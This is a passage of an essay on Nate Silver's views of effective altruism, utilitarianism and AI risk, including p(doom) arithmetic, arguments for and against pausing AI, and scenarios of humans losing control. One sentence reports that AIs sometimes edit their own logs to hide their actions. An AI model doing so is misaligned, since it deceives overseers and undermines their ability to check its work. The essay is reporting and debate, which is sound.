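In a simple model, people meet in pairs. An altruist gives up c to provide a larger benefit b to their partner, while an egoist gives nothing. If a share x of the population is altruistic, the average altruist gets xb − c and the average egoist gets xb. Egoists therefore do better by c, however many altruists there are. If people copy whoever is doing best, altruism dies out, even though everyone would be better off in a population of altruists, where each person gets b − c, than in one of egoists, where each gets nothing.

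The model describes most charity poorly, though. Families who receive mosquito nets don't compete with the donors, and a donor who gives away 10 percent of a good salary keeps the other 90 percent. The movement also grows by persuading people, which doesn't require its members to be richer than everyone else.

Silver is more convincing when he says that people will exploit a movement that is bad at detecting fraud. He made the same argument about academics whose politics distort their expertise. But his remedy, being "somewhat partial" toward one's own group, doesn't suit the case he cares about most, that of Sam Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists trusted Bankman-Fried partly because he was an insider who talked like them and shared their causes. They needed audits and people willing to ask rude questions, because more loyalty to the group would have protected him.

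### Utilitarianism, strict and otherwise

Much of Silver's criticism is of strict utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. He especially dislikes Singer's suggestion that people who have given to charity should still feel guilty about a nice dinner with French wine. He prefers a compromise and thinks it is reasonable to ask people to give 10 percent of their income.

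In the book, Silver asks readers whether it would be moral for someone to painlessly kill the ten people who matter most to them if that would save eleven random strangers. McCluskey admits he is too selfish to accept the utilitarian answer. But the example mixes two issues, because most people would also refuse to kill ten strangers to save eleven others. Their refusal may show that they object to killing and reveal little about whether they may favour their friends.

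McCluskey adds that Silver makes the movement sound more utilitarian than it is. Singer and a few others inspired it, but most of the people who decide where the money goes reject pure utilitarianism. Wiblin, who is part of the movement, made a similar point. He had hoped from the start effective altruism would keep the idea of helping others a lot with little sacrifice and drop the unpleasant parts of utilitarianism.

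Silver also thinks strict utilitarianism is too complicated to apply, and says he is "almost ready to endorse" rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian follows the general rules that would have the best consequences, without recalculating for each act. Wiblin likes this in practice but raises a standard objection. A rule can include exceptions, as in "never lie except to save a life", and someone who keeps adding them ends up judging each act separately again.

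Silver also says that rule utilitarianism amounts to solving for the equilibrium, because both involve asking what happens if everyone behaves a certain way, but the two can give opposite answers. In the model above, altruism is the best rule for everyone to follow, but the equilibrium is egoism. Silver's worry about exploitation depends on this difference, so he needs rules that are good when everyone follows them and hard for cheats to abuse. One such rule might be "Help strangers, but check the accounts."

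### Breaking up the movement

Silver suggested to Wiblin that effective altruism should split, as Standard Oil did, perhaps into American and Oxford branches, or into separate organisations for philanthropy and existential risk. The groups could compete and meet at an annual conference. Wiblin sympathised, because outsiders struggle to tell whether effective altruists focus on poverty or AI. Olvera's complaint in 2026 that the movement is "being judged by its loudest minority" strengthens the case for a split, since a charity that distributes nets gains nothing from sharing a name with people who predict human extinction. But new names wouldn't have limited the damage from FTX if all the groups had still relied on the same few donors.

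Silver's later comments have been brief. In the 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies*, Cowen asked Silver what he had last learned from academic political science. Silver struggled to answer, then mentioned effective altruism as something interesting that had come out of academic circles. In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *Monthly Roundup 44* repeated Silver's advice not to invest political capital in "sketchy people". The advice was general, though it fits Bankman-Fried well.

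### Effective altruists and COVID experts

Silver thinks effective altruists, like COVID experts, consulted too few outsiders and leave openings for people who exploit their good intentions. But he is more generous about effective altruists' motives. He says their hearts are in the right place and attributes their mistakes to naivety, whereas he blames politics for much of what went wrong among academics. He also told Carroll that good and bad belong in separate buckets. He weighed the movement's early warnings about AI and its success in getting billionaires to give more wisely against the damage Bankman-Fried did. When he discussed COVID with Wiblin, he mostly listed failures. Public health experts could ask him to weigh the lives that vaccines saved against those failures in the same way.

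Silver may be easier on effective altruists than on epidemiologists partly because he knows them better. Effective altruists heard that he was writing about risk and invited him to their events, and he spent years talking to people in and around the movement, while the COVID chapter shrank to a page and a half. But he is harder on them in one respect, because he thinks one donor's fraud should significantly lower people's opinion of the whole movement. It would be strange to judge epidemiology by its single worst adviser.

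## How Silver reasons about AI risk

Effective altruists and rationalists worried about AI long before most people did, and Silver came to share some of their worry. People usually express this worry as p(doom), their estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin summed up the view in *On the Edge* as a p(doom) of 2 to 20 percent.

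People define p(doom) differently. Silver pointed out that some people count as doom a future in which everyone survives but AIs and a few chief executives make 90 percent of the world's decisions. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give different estimates.

Silver's figure is as high as it is partly because he trusts AI experts. The book discusses a tournament in which, by Wiblin's rough account, superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) gave AI a 0.2 percent chance of causing doom, and AI experts gave it 2 percent. Silver sided with the experts. He thinks most of them already know about the biases that good forecasters guard against and understand the technology better. Wiblin objected that people may become AI experts because they already fear AI. Silver agreed, but said that a survey that included engineers at AI companies also found a fair amount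 of worry, with some medians as high as 5 or 10 percent. His reply is reasonable, since people who build AI have reasons to play down the danger.

Silver is less worried about AI than the most pessimistic experts. According to McCluskey, he prefers to consider a range of models and finds Yudkowsky too much of a hedgehog, meaning someone who relies on one big idea.

### What the range implies

Suppose that building advanced AI brings a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with never building it. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value is

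(1 − p)G − pL.

The gamble breaks even when L is (1 − p)/p times G, which is 49 times at 2 percent, 9 times at 10 percent and 4 times at 20 percent. Someone who thinks catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good should therefore build AI if the risk is 2 percent, the low end of Silver's range, and refuse if it is 10 percent or 20 percent, the high end.

A loss four times the gain need not be extreme. If extinction would destroy all the value of the future, and AI that went well would make the future 25 percent better, the loss is four times the gain. Someone who strictly maximised expected value would then accept a 20 percent risk of extinction for any improvement above 25 percent. This is the same kind of bet as Bankman-Fried's coin flip with the world, but at better odds. Silver thinks people can reasonably refuse such one-off bets even when their expected value is positive,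 so the formula can't settle the question for him.

### How big AI could be

The size of the gain depends on how important AI turns out to be. Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions by impact. An invention one step higher has ten times the impact, and inventions at that level appear about a tenth as often. A 7 comes along once a decade, an 8 once a century and a 9 once a millennium.

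Mowshowitz quotes the book's full list in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Post-it notes are a 6.0 and credit cards a low 7, while cars, electricity and the internet are 8s. The 9s include fire, agriculture, the printing press and nuclear weapons. A 10 begins a new epoch for the planet, and Silver's main example is AI taking humans' dominant position. The scale's frequencies are approximate, since the printing press and nuclear weapons arrived only about 500 years apart. The scale also ranks inventions mostly in hindsight, so the rarity of 9s is weak evidence about AI.

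The book includes a chart of how well things might turn out at each level AI could reach. At level 10, the chart gives even odds of a very good and a very bad result. If nearly all the danger lies at that level, a p(doom) of 2 to 20 percent corresponds to a 4 to 40 percent chance that AI reaches it.

Mowshowitz thinks the chart is too pessimistic about level 8 and too optimistic about level 10. He thinks AI would reach at least level 8 even if the models stopped improving soon, and that it could hardly reach 9 without going on to 10. At level 10 he expects humans to lose control even if engineers have learned to make AIs obey, because people who handed their decisions to AIs would outcompete those who didn't, so nearly everyone would do the same. Silver makes a similar argument about altruists, who he thinks lose to people who compete harder.

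Mowshowitz also observes that most people who expect AI to turn out well are predicting that it will stop at about 8. Few of them argue that humans would do well at 10. Silver gives humans even odds of doing well at 10, but his relative calm in 2024 also depended on a forecast that progress would slow.

### Against a long halt

Silver argued in 2024 that it would be selfish for people in rich countries to stop AI for decades, though short pauses could be reasonable. He told Wiblin that if every country lived as well as Norway, he might agree to concentrate on making human flourishing last. But the world is far from that, and he said growth in world GDP had peaked around the 1970s.

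Wiblin liked the argument, because someone in poverty has far more to gain from AI than someone whose life is already good. He added that poor people have almost no say in how much risk the world takes. American voters and a handful of Chinese officials can influence it, but Nigerians can't. This weakens the charge of selfishness, since a reckless company would also impose its choice on the poor. Silver mentioned an idea from Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, to pick citizens at random to deliberate, as in a jury.

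Silver also worries about a future he calls "hyper-commodified casino capitalism", in which companies use algorithms to charge each customer the most that person will pay. If he is right, his case against a halt is weaker, because companies would keep much of the gain he expects to reach the poor.

A short pause is easier to defend. Wiblin asked how much delay people should accept to bring the risk down from 20 percent to 15. Suppose that the delay costs a share d of the gain, and that catastrophe is k times as bad as success is good. Delay is better if

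0.85(1 − d) − 0.15k > 0.80 − 0.20k,

which simplifies to d < (1 + k)/17. With k = 1, it is worth giving up almost 12 percent of the benefits, and with k = 4 about 29 percent. A halt of several decades costs far more than that, at least for people alive today, many of whom would die before it ended. The calculation assumes that delay really would reduce the risk, which depends on what researchers do with the time.

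Silver also imagined a button that would stop AI development permanently, and said the key point was that people would get another chance to press it in ten years. If so, they would lose little by leaving it alone for now. He thought language models had entered a slower period, and expected "plateaus or limits" because companies needed more and more computing power and had a finite amount of human text to train on. He thought a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was unlikely. His case for waiting depended on this forecast, because if AI could escape human control within those ten years, people might not get another chance to press the button.

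### Altman's bet

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also reasons in expected values. In Silver's account of their mid-2022 conversation, Altman said that AI might do catastrophic harm to civilisation, but that it would end global poverty and extend lives, so the risk was worth taking. Silver doesn't think Altman would bet the world on a coin flip, as Bankman-Fried said he would. One of Silver's sources thought Altman might take the bet with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would mean treating catastrophe as at most nine times as bad as success is good.

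Silver trusts Altman more because Altman is indiscreet. Altman has said that he values his friends and family far above strangers, which no strict utilitarian would say. Silver also rejects the suspicion, common on the American left, that Altman talks about the dangers of AI because it is good for business.

Wiblin saw two further differences. Bankman-Fried hid his gamble from FTX's depositors, whereas Altman has openly said that AI could kill everyone, so other people can try to regulate him. The depositors also stood to gain nothing from Bankman-Fried's bets, while almost everyone could benefit from AI. Both differences matter, but warning people about a risk doesn't mean they have agreed to it. Altman's candour helps only people with some power over OpenAI, and Wiblin himself says most of the world has none.

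Silver thinks the engineers have some leverage, because they can leave. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (September 2026) described how dozens of politicians around the world called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher quit over safety fears.

### From plateaus to "unhinged"

Silver was still fairly relaxed about the pace of AI a year after the book came out. In July 2025 he told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that progress over the previous year had been at about the 40th percentile of his expectations. He stood by his forecast that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters, while Cowen expected it within one or two. Silver thought language models did badly when a situation kept changing, as it does in poker. He suspected that their gold-medal result in the Math Olympiad, a competition for school students, was partly due to teaching to the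 test. He had also become less convinced that AI would set off an intelligence explosion.

Around the same time, in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would soon "blow our socks off" and another 25 percent chance that it would do so a decade or more later. That left a 50 percent chance that AI would matter more than the internet or the car without fundamentally reshaping human life. If the first two cases mean level 10, the even odds in his book imply a 25 percent chance of a very bad result, slightly above his own range, but he may have meant something milder than level 10.

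He also talked to people who were far more alarmed, including Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares was a guest on Risky Business, the podcast Silver hosts with the writer Maria Konnikova. According to Pushkin's page for the episode, *Society is betting on AI*, Soares wants a complete stop to AI development. In early 2026 Silver published a newsletter called "The singularity won't be gentle", a title that contradicts Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity".

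By November, Silver himself sounded alarmed. On the 24th, he shared his newsletter *AI is moving way too fast* and called the situation "increasingly unhinged" (Silver, 2026). He wrote that it seemed insane for OpenAI, Anthropic and others to race towards recursive superintelligence (AI that keeps improving itself) without "a confident plan to control it".

The plateaus Silver had expected in 2024 hadn't appeared. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) summarises a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the work. This kind of feedback could start an intelligence explosion, though a single doubling doesn't amount to one.

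In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of the research as possible to their AIs. She expects this to speed up progress and reduce human oversight, even though AIs already sometimes edit their own logs to hide what they have done.

Others went further than Silver. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, though many people remained sceptical.

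Silver could have become this alarmed without changing his values. In November he complained about speed and the lack of a plan, and someone can make that complaint and still think that a halt of several decades would be unfair to the poor. His forecast has changed, and someone who expects self-improving AI soon can't count on having ten years before the next chance to press the button.

### Economists for COVID, anthropologists for AI

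Silver's explicit comparison of COVID and AI is about who gives the advice. He told Wiblin that too few economists had advised on COVID policy, and that AI safety might have "almost the reverse problem". He worries about groupthink in both cases, but AI safety already has plenty of people who like models and numbers. He would add people like the anthropologists and linguists who talk to the aliens in science-fiction films. He would also like more religious believers to study AI, because it raises questions about consciousness.

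In both cases, he thinks a group of similar people overlooks what outsiders would notice. During COVID, economists could have estimated the cost of closing schools. It is less clear what an anthropologist would change about an AI company's safety plan, but people who study institutions might help predict how companies and governments will behave under competition. Mowshowitz thinks this behavior remains a problem even after engineers have learned to control AI. Wiblin thought the shortage of outsiders was slowly correcting itself as more people took an interest.

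Silver doesn't always follow his own advice about outsiders. In the forecasting tournament, the superforecasters supplied the outside view and estimated the risk at a tenth of the experts' figure, but Silver preferred the experts. He argues that AI experts already reason like good forecasters, and he presumably doesn't think the people who ran COVID policy did. But he is a Riverian with a favourable opinion of other Riverians, and he offered no test of that opinion.

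### Raising or folding on AI

Silver took a middle course on AI in 2024. He wanted development to continue but was open to short pauses and to stopping later. On COVID, he had called middle courses the worst option. He didn't apply that raise-or-fold rule to AI, though one could reasonably ask whether it would fit.

In the pandemic, the case for extremes came from the threshold at R = 1, and AI may have a threshold too. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, slowing down the most careful company achieves little while its rivals carry on. A partial slowdown would then delay the benefits and leave most of the risk, so the sensible choices would be Soares's complete stop or full speed. But if each extra month of safety research makes AI a little less dangerous, a moderate slowdown can reduce the risk enough to justify delaying the benefits, and the rule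 favoring extremes doesn't apply.

A pause can also be short and still count as a raise if every leading company joins it, but only a law can make them all join. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want something in between. According to *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026), he argued in September 2026 that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he followed this with a second essay, which set out five things that legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

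The comparison with COVID breaks down because governments can't get the same feedback on AI risk. During the pandemic, they could estimate R within weeks and tighten their rules if it rose above 1. Nobody can measure p(doom) that way, so a government that chose a middle course on AI might not learn that it was failing until it was too late.

### Who believes what about AI

People in the River hold nearly every position on AI. Altman is building it, Soares wants to stop it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up. Andreessen has dismissed the danger on the grounds that "AI is just math". Amodei runs one of the leading companies and says the industry is moving too fast.

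Academics and liberal writers also disagree with each other. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI as something like a separate species. They count even electricity and the internet, both 8s on Silver's scale, as "normal". In 2025 Silver gave a 50 percent chance to an outcome fairly close to the one they expect, although they are university researchers of the kind his scheme would put in the Village.

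Piper, by contrast, takes loss of control seriously and wants the government to regulate the companies. She writes for The Argument, a liberal magazine, but has also long been involved in effective altruism, so she could belong to either group. Two days after her article, Thompson, another liberal journalist, left open whether AI workers' fears were justified or rested on misconceptions about AI and China.

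Politicians may also divide over AI. In Newsweek's *Nate Silver’s midterm predictions on "end of the Trump era" and AI* (2026), Silver described November's elections as an early test of voters' attitudes to AI and data centres. The Democrats won, and Irwin and colleagues concluded that "voters hate unchecked AI", although other issues also decided votes. They expected the party to split over what to do about AI, because very different kinds of Democrats had won. Most voters belong to neither of Silver's elites. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a conversation with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Silver said that Silicon Valley had lost touch with the rest of the country's concerns.

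Silver could reply that he defines the River by how people reason, whatever they conclude. Altman and Soares both weigh probabilities against stakes and differ mainly about the probabilities. That is a fair defence, but it means knowing that someone belongs to the River doesn't help us decide whether to trust their estimate. It also means that when Silver accused AI companies in November 2026 of racing ahead without a plan, he was criticising people who reason much as he does.
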